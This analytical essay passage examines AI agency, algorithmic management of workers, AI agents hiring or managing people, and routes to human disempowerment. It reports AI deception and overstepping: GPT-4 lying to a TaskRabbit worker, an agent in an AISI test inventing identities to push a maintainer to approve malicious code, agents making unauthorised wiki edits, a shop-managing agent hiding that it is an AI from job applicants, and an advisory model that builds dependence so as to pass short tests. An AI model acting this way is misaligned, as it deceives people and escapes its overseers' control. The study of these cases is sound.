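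Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument for control on a distinction between intelligence and power. A system can be very good at a task and still have no authority to spend money or change a database. Engineers already limit what unreliable components can do, through methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and restricting each program to the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They also argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep control, since an agent that often does the wrong thing is a bad product.

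This reason is strongest where the mistake hurts the company. If an agent deletes its owner's files, the owner will complain or stop paying, but a company may lose nothing if its recommendation system makes users more hostile to their neighbours. Competition can also reward a firm for removing a supervisor before it knows whether that is safe, as in Gwern's trading example. Because control is partly a recommendation in their essay, companies' failures to exercise it don't refute the whole view, but they do count against the prediction that ordinary incentives will be enough.

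Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI forecasters have since come close to the best humans, and AI has out-persuaded champion debaters, mainly by writing more and faster. Neither result refutes the prediction, because the forecasting trend still suggests only that AI will match the best humans, and someone persuaded to give part of a £1 bonus to charity has hardly acted against their own interests. But the results weaken the idea that a natural limit on persuasion will protect people.

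### Four questions in place of one

Much of the disagreement arises because "tool" covers four separate questions: who sets the goal, who acts, who can predict the result and who answers for it. With a hammer, the answer to all four is normally the person holding it, but with AI systems the answer differs from one question to another.

| System | Who sets the end? | Who acts? | Who can predict the result? | Who answers for it? |
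|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power drill | The user | The user | The user | The user, or the maker if it is faulty |
| Online shop's search | The shop and the customer | The software ranks, the customer buys | The shop, on average | The shop, for the ranking |
| Chatbot that drafts a letter | The user, though training affects the draft | The user sends it | The user, after reading the draft | Mainly the user |
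| Coding agent left to run overnight | The user sets the task, the agent chooses the steps | The agent | Nobody in detail | The user, the developer or both |

A program can be a tool and still steer the person using it, because it may be somebody else's tool. Dron says that Amazon's search mainly promotes products Amazon wants to sell, so it is more Amazon's tool than the shopper's. The loan adviser that sent the deadline message likewise served the lender's purposes. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) gives the everyday version of the tool view, that with AI, as with rockets and medicines, "it matters who uses it and how". That is true, but a borrower who reads the message may not know that the lender is using the system on her.

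An agent can act and still serve only its user's goal, as when a program books the train its user asked for. Whether the program also pursues other goals depends on what its training rewarded, and watching it book one train won't reveal that.

Predictability doesn't settle the other matters either. A casino can predict its takings from a thousand spins of a roulette wheel, but not where the ball will land next. A developer may know that an agent completes 95% of its tasks without knowing which ones will fail or how. That average may be good enough when a failure means a misspelt email, but it is much less reassuring when the agent could take an action that nobody can undo.

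In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted beyond their instructions, sometimes on other organisations' computers. Willison (2026) quotes Wikimedia's confirmation that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis. People who see AI as an agent take such incidents as evidence that these systems choose some of their own steps, and some admirers compare the systems to conquerors. Huahai sees the incidents as engineering failures by software that can take consequential actions, and objects that words such as "conspire" suggest human motives without showing that the software has any. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi reject the views that AI is a machine god or a mere parrot. They describe a language model as a vast store of human stories and practical knowledge that can narrate itself and act out its narratives in the world.

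These readings differ mainly over whether the agents had goals of their own. All of them are consistent with the agents having acted in ways nobody had told them to. The incidents therefore do little to settle what AI is, but they weaken any claim that a system is safe because it is only a tool, since that claim depends on someone being able to direct it.

We can decide who is responsible for what an AI does without settling the argument about ends. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite even though the dog isn't a tool and the owner never told it to bite. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Thomas Ptacek, who tells his colleagues that they have always been responsible for the code they merge, whether or not a language model wrote it. This is a sound rule for a programmer who reads the code first. If an agent produces more code than she can read, she may still take the blame for a mistake,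 but she has lost much of her chance to prevent it.

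## Are people already used as instruments by AI systems?

Some warehouse workers, delivery drivers and shop assistants are already instruments of AI systems, in the sense that they carry out steps a system has chosen, towards a goal they did not set. In nearly every documented case, a company or a laboratory set the goal, and the AI chose only the steps.

Four questions help to compare the cases: who set the goal, whether the person could refuse, whether the person knew what was choosing the steps, and who profits. Most employees already work towards someone else's goal and for someone else's profit, so the questions about refusal and knowledge matter most.

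### People paced by software

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time and judge work. In a warehouse, software may direct a picker to a shelf, time her and alert a manager if she falls behind. Jason Thatcher, a professor of information systems quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), sees a growing number of systems that oversee workers instead of helping them.

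Such software can raise the required pace without anybody deciding to. Suppose five pickers handle 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, and the software sets the target at 90% of their average. The target is 90, and only the slowest picker misses it. If he leaves, the average rises to 105 and the target to 94.5, so the picker who handles 90 an hour now misses it, although she hasn't slowed down. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas but does consider how a worker's colleagues perform, though it may not use this formula.

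Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers for a 2023 report. 41% said they had been injured at work, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion. Injured workers may have been more willing to respond. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's own staff had linked the speed of work to injuries in an internal study, and that the company had rejected a proposal to relax its pace requirements. Amazon replied that the study was faulty.

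Neither report separates the effect of the software from that of heavy, repetitive work. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) came closer by combining 94 samples from studies of electronic monitoring in many kinds of jobs. Monitoring correlated with stress at 0.11 and hardly at all with performance. The average harm from being watched therefore seems small, and warehouse injuries probably come more from the pace that monitoring enforces than from being watched.

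On platforms, software can also set workers' pay. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it began to set each trip's price by algorithm. Uber disputes the findings. Drivers can decline a trip, but they can't see how Uber calculated the offer.

The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who serves a machine a "reverse centaur". In automation theory, a "centaur" is a person whom a machine assists, such as someone driving a car. On NetGalley, the publisher's description of Doctorow's June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, defines a reverse centaur as someone whom technology forces to work at an inhuman pace. His main example, which Techdirt quotes, is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the cabin track the driver's eyes and mouth, and the driver loses points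 for looking the wrong way. Amazon needs a driver only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, expects nearly all such arrangements to fail, because work gets worse when nobody with knowledge contributes to it. His prediction is reasonable for journalism or medicine, but less convincing for parcel delivery, since parcels can arrive without the driver contributing any ideas.

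### People who approve what they cannot check

Doctorow applies the same idea to hospitals. A hospital could use an AI that reads scans to give its radiologists a second opinion, which would take more time but catch more tumours. Or it could dismiss most of its radiologists and have the rest sign off on the AI's readings very quickly. He argues that their main function would then be to take the blame when the AI is wrong.

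Radiologists were short of time well before today's AI. Robert McDonald and colleagues (2015) found that at one large American medical centre, the number of CT and MRI images a radiologist had to interpret per minute of the working day rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010, which leaves less than four seconds for each image.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they were told came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A real system would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is harder to stay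 alert for rare ones.

Radiologists can use AI and still exercise their own judgment. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings than in standard screening, where two read every mammogram, and found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). The software directed their attention to the cases that needed it. A hospital could lose that benefit if it used the time saved to give each radiologist twice as many patients.

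What people call the software may also affect how well they check it. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an experiment in which Wiles and her colleagues had people treat AI agents as fellow employees. Responsibility shifted away from the humans, and their reviews got worse. In a related survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 31% said they already described AI as a teammate or employee.

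The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a technology fails, its human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

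The driver had been looking at her phone, and investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash, so she deserved some of the blame. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that automation predictably causes in people who monitor it, and only the driver faced a criminal charge.

An approver is an instrument in a weaker sense than a picker, because the goal is partly her own. A radiologist, for example, wants the right diagnosis. But she may not have chosen how many scans she reads per hour, and her approvals can still help the hospital's budget when she no longer has time to serve the patient.

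### Agents that hire people

In a test that OpenAI described in March 2023, its model GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. A worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model wrote the lie itself, but the evaluators set up the task, used TaskRabbit on its behalf and gave it other help. The test showed that a language model could deceive someone into helping, but not that it would seek help unprompted.

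RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for errands, opened on 1 February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of the site's listings, explains that software can search for workers, book them and manage tasks without a person clicking anything. Workers set their own hourly rates. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the founders built the site in a day and a half, and nearly 600,000 people have since registered.

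A large number of registered workers does not mean there is much work, however. The study found that the homepage's figure of 12,049 tasks was best understood as a running total of places for workers, including places on old tasks, rather than a count of open jobs. According to Futurism, the site had plenty of people but hardly any agents in its early weeks. Later, the usual job was to stand in public with a sign saying that an AI had hired the person holding it.

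The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour, but none contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days, and every task turned out to be advertising for AI companies.

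Artificial Studio (2026), summarising an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, calls the story of agents hiring people untrue. That claim is second-hand, and it is too sweeping because the site does accept tasks from software. But the identifier on a listing shows only whether it came from a program or a web browser, and a program may have posted it because its owner typed "find someone to hold this sign".

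### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and prices, interviewed applicants by phone and selected the staff. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where another agent starts up roughly every 30 minutes to handle orders, email and permits, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026).

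Luna's hiring is a small case of an AI steering people by predicting their reactions. A summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. At least one applicant found out by accident. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said he couldn't see the interviewer's face and Luna replied that it had none.

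In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. The logs show that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and that for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which draws on reporting by TIME, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a staff member asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that the question was leading. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

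The firing is therefore poor evidence that an AI had power over people, but Luna was more independent in its everyday management. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted under Luna's name in the shop's second week, the agent lists supplier orders and changes to staff schedules that no human approved in advance. An AI's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also told a reporter it had signed the lease, which legally required a human. But the staff describe much the same division of labour. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. It also messaged employees late at night and posted one person's salary where colleagues could see it. One employee said she had to "boss the boss"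 because Luna forgot things.

Luna tightened the rules on phone use after seeing an employee on a phone during a quiet spell, according to Moneywise.

The staff know that Luna, an AI, manages them, and Andon Labs employs them on guaranteed pay, so Luna can't cut off their income on its own. Leaving would still mean losing a job they may need. One worker told TIME that the arrangement is "nauseating, but I'm here because I need work", as quoted in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. Another told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had.

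The shop itself has not yet made money, and its balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they want to learn what such agents can and cannot do. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose beyond marketing. Whether the purpose is research or marketing, the beneficiary is Andon Labs.

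### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to use a person to get malicious code into a public software project, though nobody had asked it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. Changes to the project needed approval from a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after it. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how the agent invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer saw that it was malicious and refused.

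AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had not told that agent to deceive anyone, and its investigators concluded that the deception arose from the agent's attempt to complete the task.

They also give reasons for caution. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, though it sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. They can't yet tell how fully the agent understood that the people were real. The models are not available to the public in this configuration.

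The maintainer never became an instrument, because they did not take the step the agent had chosen. They could refuse because they had the time and skill to examine the code, and they didn't need to know that an AI had written it. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance, and no technical barrier, stopped the agent from succeeding.

The four questions give these answers:

| Person | Who set the end? | Could they refuse? | Did they know? | Who gains? |
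|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | The company | Only by risking the job | Yes, though not always how the target works | The company |
| Radiologist signing AI readings | The hospital, and partly the radiologist | Formally yes, but often without time to check | Yes | The hospital, and patients if the readings are good |
| TaskRabbit worker, 2023 | The evaluators | Yes | No | The evaluators, and the worker if paid |
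| RentAHuman worker | Usually whoever runs the agent | Yes | Yes, but not always who is behind it | The advertiser, the site and any worker who gets paid |
| Andon Market employee | Andon Labs | Yes, at the cost of a job | Yes, but not always at the interview | Andon Labs, and the employee through wages |
| Software maintainer | AISI set the task, the agent chose to target the maintainer | Yes, and did | Suspected the code, perhaps not the AI | Nobody |

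### Instruments of the firm

The strongest reading of this table is that AI uses nobody. Companies have paced workers with stopwatches and conveyor belts for more than a century, and nobody thought those devices were in charge. If Amazon wanted slower picking, it could change the target, and the software would enforce the new one. If the software broke down, Amazon could hire supervisors to do the same job. On this view, calling a picker the instrument of an AI system is inaccurate and, worse, draws attention away from the people who could change her conditions.

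Doctorow largely shares this view. *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast interview with him, summarises his argument that the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work matter more than what the technology can do. The law also supports this view. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, so an unpaid worker can't sue it, and when an agent "hires" somebody, the other party to the contract has to be its developer, the account owner or the platform.

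This objection is right about pacing software. A program that applies a fixed target to a picker fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, as does the thermostat in their example. The company that adjusts the program is the agent, so it is the one using the picker.

The objection is weaker against Luna. A shop owner can use her staff through a manager, and the manager can use them too, by choosing whom to hire and what to tell them. Andon Labs wanted a profitable shop, but Luna worked out for itself that it might recruit more easily by not saying it was an AI. Still, the company could read the messages and overrule the agent, and it is responsible for both. It remains the main user of the staff and can't pass the blame to Luna, just as Uber should not have been able to pass all the blame to a driver.

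### When the AI itself would be the user

An AI would itself be using people only if it chose their steps based on how it expected them to respond, and for an end that its owner did not set and would not accept. It wouldn't need legal standing, since fraudsters can use people under false names. It wouldn't need to profit either, just as a thief who gives the money away has still used the clerk who opened the safe.

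Luna's silence at interviews meets the first of these conditions but not the second, because hiring staff was part of its assignment. The agent in AISI's test comes closer. AISI gave it the final goal of solving the challenge, but along the way it adopted the goal of getting the malicious code approved, which AISI neither wanted nor knew about. Similarly, an employee who bribes an official to win a contract for her firm has used that official, even if the firm would have been horrified. The firm may still be liable for pressuring her and failing to supervise her, and AISI likewise accepts that its own choices helped make the incident possible.

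The incident doesn't show whether the agent would have continued against its operators' wishes, because AISI's instructions did not rule out deceiving people. Its staff hadn't thought that necessary for models trained to behave well. An agent that stops approaching people as soon as someone forbids it is badly supervised but still under its operators' control, whereas one that looks for ways around the ban has an aim they no longer control. Repeating the challenge with an explicit ban, on a closed network with simulated maintainers, would test directly which kind this agent is.

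## Could AI steering take the course of events out of human hands?

AI steering could take the course of events out of human hands, but nobody has shown that any route to that outcome works from start to finish. A system with its own aims would have to get people to act for it without any of them raising the alarm. A government or company would have to shut out rival sources of advice. Institutions could also hand their decisions to AI without anyone planning the outcome, but they would have to keep doing so after the harm became visible.

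*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence alone does not meet this standard. A city may be unable to run its traffic lights without software, but its people remain in charge if their council can replace the software or set it to favour buses.

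### A system that plans through people

In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He thinks people could build a system capable of this by then, and that incentives and poor coordination mean somebody will. It looks technically hard to give such a system the goals its designers intend, so some systems will have other goals, and taking power from people would help achieve many of those goals.

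To work by steering people, such a system would have to keep an aim its owners would reject, predict how particular people would respond to it, get enough of them to hand over money, access or authority, and hold on to these once others noticed. The agent in AISI's test tried something like the middle steps, and one maintainer stopped it.

The biggest weakness of an AI's plan to steer events is the number of people it needs. The AI can recover from a wrong prediction by approaching someone else, but it may not recover from a report to the police. Suppose a plan needs 30 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting something odd. The chance that nobody does is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With only five people, it rises to about 77%. A plan is therefore easier to hide if machines do more of the work, or if each person sees only a harmless piece of it, such as an order for a pump.

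### A government or company that steers a population

Here the AI does what its owner wants, which is to gain votes, sales or obedience. The owner needs a channel that many people rely on, enough influence over them to weaken elections, courts or the press, and a way to keep control when people object.

Forethought, a research organisation, gives several reasons to expect attempts to steer people with AI. Access to the best AI will probably be unequal. If people learn about the world mainly through AI assistants, whoever controls the assistants can influence millions of people by changing one system. A company might also train an assistant to increase its profits without noticing how that biases the answers.

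As an invented example, suppose 40% of voters use the same assistant, and it switches one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other. That is 0.4% of all voters, which moves the gap between the two candidates by 0.8 percentage points. This could decide a close election, but the winner would still face judges, journalists and another election. To keep control, the winner would have to use the office to weaken those checks.

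AI could weaken people's control over events without persuading them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes democracy as a system in which voters restrict what a government can do by threatening to remove it. A government can also restrict voters, for example by limiting free speech, and AI may help those in power do so. Forethought adds that AI surveillance could be used to find and punish people whose messages suggest unwelcome opinions. The modest, fading effects of chatbots on political opinion therefore don't limit how much control people could lose this way.

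The hardest part of this scenario to achieve is keeping out other sources of information. Propaganda has usually needed many willing helpers, and the more it distorts, the more opposition it can provoke. Forethought expects AI to replace many of the helpers. But the rulers could be misled too, because their own AI systems would learn from the same distorted information. If the rulers stayed in control, a few people would still direct events, though most would have no say.

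### Gradual disempowerment

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a process that could disempower humanity even if nobody builds an AI system that deceives people and seeks power. The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people may still vote and shop, but they lose the leverage that came from being needed.

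A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, which then have to do the same. As wages shrink, ordinary people account for less of the spending, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

Culture changes for a different reason. Until now, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to spread less as a result. If AI systems produce and pass on most stories and ideas, a belief can spread without keeping anyone healthy or productive.

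Governments may use AI to draft laws, advise on them and apply them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government collects 70% of its tax revenue from wages and 10% from AI companies. A general strike then threatens 70% of that revenue. If the two shares swap, the strike threatens only 10%, and the companies have a stronger bargaining position than the workers. A security force made up of machines would also remove an old check on rulers, which is that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

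These changes can reinforce one another. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbying and media, laws can then favour further automation, and people may come to see human judgment as slow and risky. Each decision can look reasonable to whoever makes it. Some of the AI systems would steer people, for example towards a purchase, but none would have to aim at the final result.

The weakest part of the argument is its last step, which assumes that people with money, votes and armies will keep giving up control after they can see where it is leading, until they can no longer take it back.

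### Who would still be in charge?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online reply, accepts that AI may end most wages but argues that if AI systems own nothing, the income would go to the people who own capital, and governments could tax it. Competition might force owners to stop supervising their AI, but not to let it keep the profits. The owners would also remain the customers for culture. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

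The reply's strongest argument is about the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If their AI is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend, they can ask it whether they are about to lose power. They are also few enough to make a deal with one another. The reply therefore predicts that power will become concentrated among a few people unless AI is misaligned. Its rough guess is that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

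This is a good reason to doubt that everybody would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to anyone outside the few dozen. The argument is less convincing when it treats ownership as control. A shareholder who can't follow what her company does still earns an income from it but has little say in how it is run. And an AI that does exactly what its developer wants will also help the developer beat a rival. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, similarly argues in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that ordinary competition can produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with that person.

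The reply also makes the best case it can for the opposite view, and describes that case as more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies and several rival blocs develop advanced AI. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies stop offering ones that tell the truth about awkward subjects. The people who could stop the process number in the hundreds and distrust one another. The reply still says this probably would not go far, partly because AI has to be truthful about whatever people can check.

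It also disputes that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss, since a wiser and better-informed system might give people more of what they want. That may be true of many decisions. The danger is in handing them over irreversibly, because people may be wrong about the system or may change their minds.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting would remain effective once the state no longer needed the voters.

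*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a harsher argument about AI systems that want resources for themselves. It argues that rights and trade protect people only while what the AI gains from people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, is worth more to it than the resources people need. Suppose it gains 5 units a year from human work, would lose 10 in a conflict, and people need land and energy worth 12. Since 15 is more than 12, the AI is better off keeping the peace. If it no longer needs human work, only the 10 remains, and it is better off taking the land and energy. A contract doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce it. The argument assumes an AI with aims of its own, so it supports the first route more than the third.

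### Would rivals, resistance and slow institutions prevent it?

Competition between AI systems is a good defense against the second route. If two parties' chatbots pull the same voters in opposite directions with equal skill, their effects may cancel out. But this works only if people hear both, and only on matters where the rivals disagree. Two video apps competing for a teenager's evening both encourage her to spend it on a screen. Rival systems might also expose an AI that was plotting, unless they came from the same model and shared its flaws. Competition does not protect against gradual disempowerment, because it drives that process.

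People can also learn to resist, as whole populations have learned to distrust official news. Forethought accepts that people aren't infinitely suggestible and that institutions adapt, but notes that they adapt at human speed while AI may change their surroundings much faster. People also have to dislike the influence to resist it, yet they gave above-average ratings to many of the Claude conversations that could have misled them.

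Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios in which AI gradually leads to catastrophe include too little organised resistance. They describe almost only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would put up no serious opposition. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

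History gives Jedlička more reason to expect that people would resist than that they would win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolts harder. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either. He thinks conflict between people who depend on AI and people it has displaced could cause the worst disruption, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive.

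Slow institutions give people time. A hospital or ministry that takes years to adopt an AI system may see it fail elsewhere first. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. This makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely. But institutions are also slow to undo their choices. Britain settled its dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846, and an early choice about which AI runs a tax office could be similarly hard to reverse. Slowness protects people least when a system can act without an institution's approval.

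Finally, influence over individual choices doesn't necessarily give control over history. If a million people each receive a push in a random direction on some yes-or-no question, the two sides will typically differ by only about 1,000 people. If one model advises them all and pushes 51% one way and 49% the other, the difference is 20,000. Even then, someone who wants a particular outcome years later has to foresee what those choices will lead to, or keep correcting course. This is a serious difficulty for the first two routes, but not for the third, which doesn't require a chosen outcome.

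### Letting AI narrow the options

Some steering leaves people better off by their own standards. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten games in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, and the fire then spread partly by chance.

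An AI trained on the game scored every possible move. The system then greyed out the moves that scored too far below the best one, and players had to choose from the rest. A single threshold controlled how much freedom they had, from picking any burning square to picking only the move the AI scored highest.

With the best threshold, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure counts squares lost to fire, with later losses counting slightly less. The AI alone played far better than unaided people, so most of the improvement over unaided play came from ruling out bad moves. The 2.31% gain over the AI came from letting people choose among the good ones.

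That small lead over the AI calls for some caution, because the researchers tried dozens of thresholds and the best of many results is usually partly luck. The lead was statistically significant when they pooled several neighbouring thresholds (p = 0.01), but if they chose that range after seeing the results, the evidence is slightly weaker than the p-value suggests. Straitouri and colleagues also point out that they tested only one toy game. They used the same threshold in every situation, although people might do better with more freedom in some situations than in others.

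The players had less freedom than someone who can ignore advice, but the system served their goal and visibly greyed out the moves it forbade. A lender could use the same method to hide every loan except the ones it profits from, and a borrower who saw only those loans might think she had chosen freely.

The method could contribute to gradual disempowerment because it picks the amount of human freedom that produces the highest score. If the AI improved until people's choices no longer raised the score, the best threshold would leave them only one option. People who want to keep a say for its own sake would have to include that in the objective or set a minimum amount of freedom that the system can't change.

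### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that manipulate people. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- Somebody makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
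- The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold for harm. Neither ban requires the company to have intended the harm. This matters because a chatbot can learn to manipulate users without anyone planning it, if users reward manipulation.

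The loan adviser's deadline message shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The message may be mere pressure if the offer really ends on Friday, but it is deceptive if the offer returns every Monday. The adviser's model also predicts that the message makes some customers sign who otherwise wouldn't. But the average loss of $25 per customer is about $61 for each person who signs, which a court might not consider significant. Across a million customers the loss is $25 million, and a regulator could argue that the group has suffered significant harm even if no single customer has.

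Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None appears to have announced a fine for manipulation by early October 2026, so it remains unclear how much harm counts as significant.

The ban is best suited to stopping companies from steering their customers. It offers less protection against governments, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It hardly applies to gradual disempowerment, which may involve no deception and no single harmful decision to challenge in court.

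### Testing for influence before release

A developer could measure a system's influence before selling it by giving it to some volunteers and not others, then comparing what the two groups believe and choose several weeks later. Carroll's group proposed a version of this for recommender systems, and Forethought suggests testing AI systems' honesty and reasoning in ways that let anyone compare the systems. Kulveit and colleagues also want measures for whole societies, such as how much of the economy depends on people and how much on AI.

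Rare harms are hard to find in a trial of ordinary size. Claude's users adopted new false beliefs in 1 conversation in 2,100. At that rate, a developer could expect about one case in a trial of 2,000 conversations and would need about 21,000 to expect ten. Testing more people who are likely to be vulnerable would help only if the developer already knew who they were.

The other difficulty is that a system could pass a test at launch and still gain control over someone later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model. In the model, a person follows the advice some of the time and otherwise does what she would have done without it. Her reliance is the share of the time she follows it. The adviser earns her approval, and she approves more of an adviser she relies on.

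In Oberman's example, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. The second answer lowers approval by 0.1 units in the current round. If the user's reliance starts at zero, it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. After this discount, the later gains total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so building dependence in the first round benefits the adviser only if the session has at least 16 rounds.

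The adviser would look perfectly helpful in a test that stopped after 15 rounds. Oberman argues that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence. He proves that no limit checked only at launch can guarantee a small loss if it doesn't account for how long the relationship will last.

He finds more promise in two safeguards that the conversation itself can't alter. A cap on reliance limits how much a person can lose of what she could secure by her own choices. Resetting the adviser's memory of her often enough, along with the reliance it has built up, removes the reward for making her dependent. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened, such as the sale of her house on bad advice. A cap also limits good advice, and an adviser without a memory can't build on what it has learned about her.

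Oberman's model contains no data on real people, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. Wiping a machine's memory wouldn't necessarily make its user trust it less, and a cap on trust seems hard to enforce. Oberman's guarantees also cover only one person and one adviser. For a whole society, he notes, an institution would have to enforce the cap, and the people running that institution also use AI.
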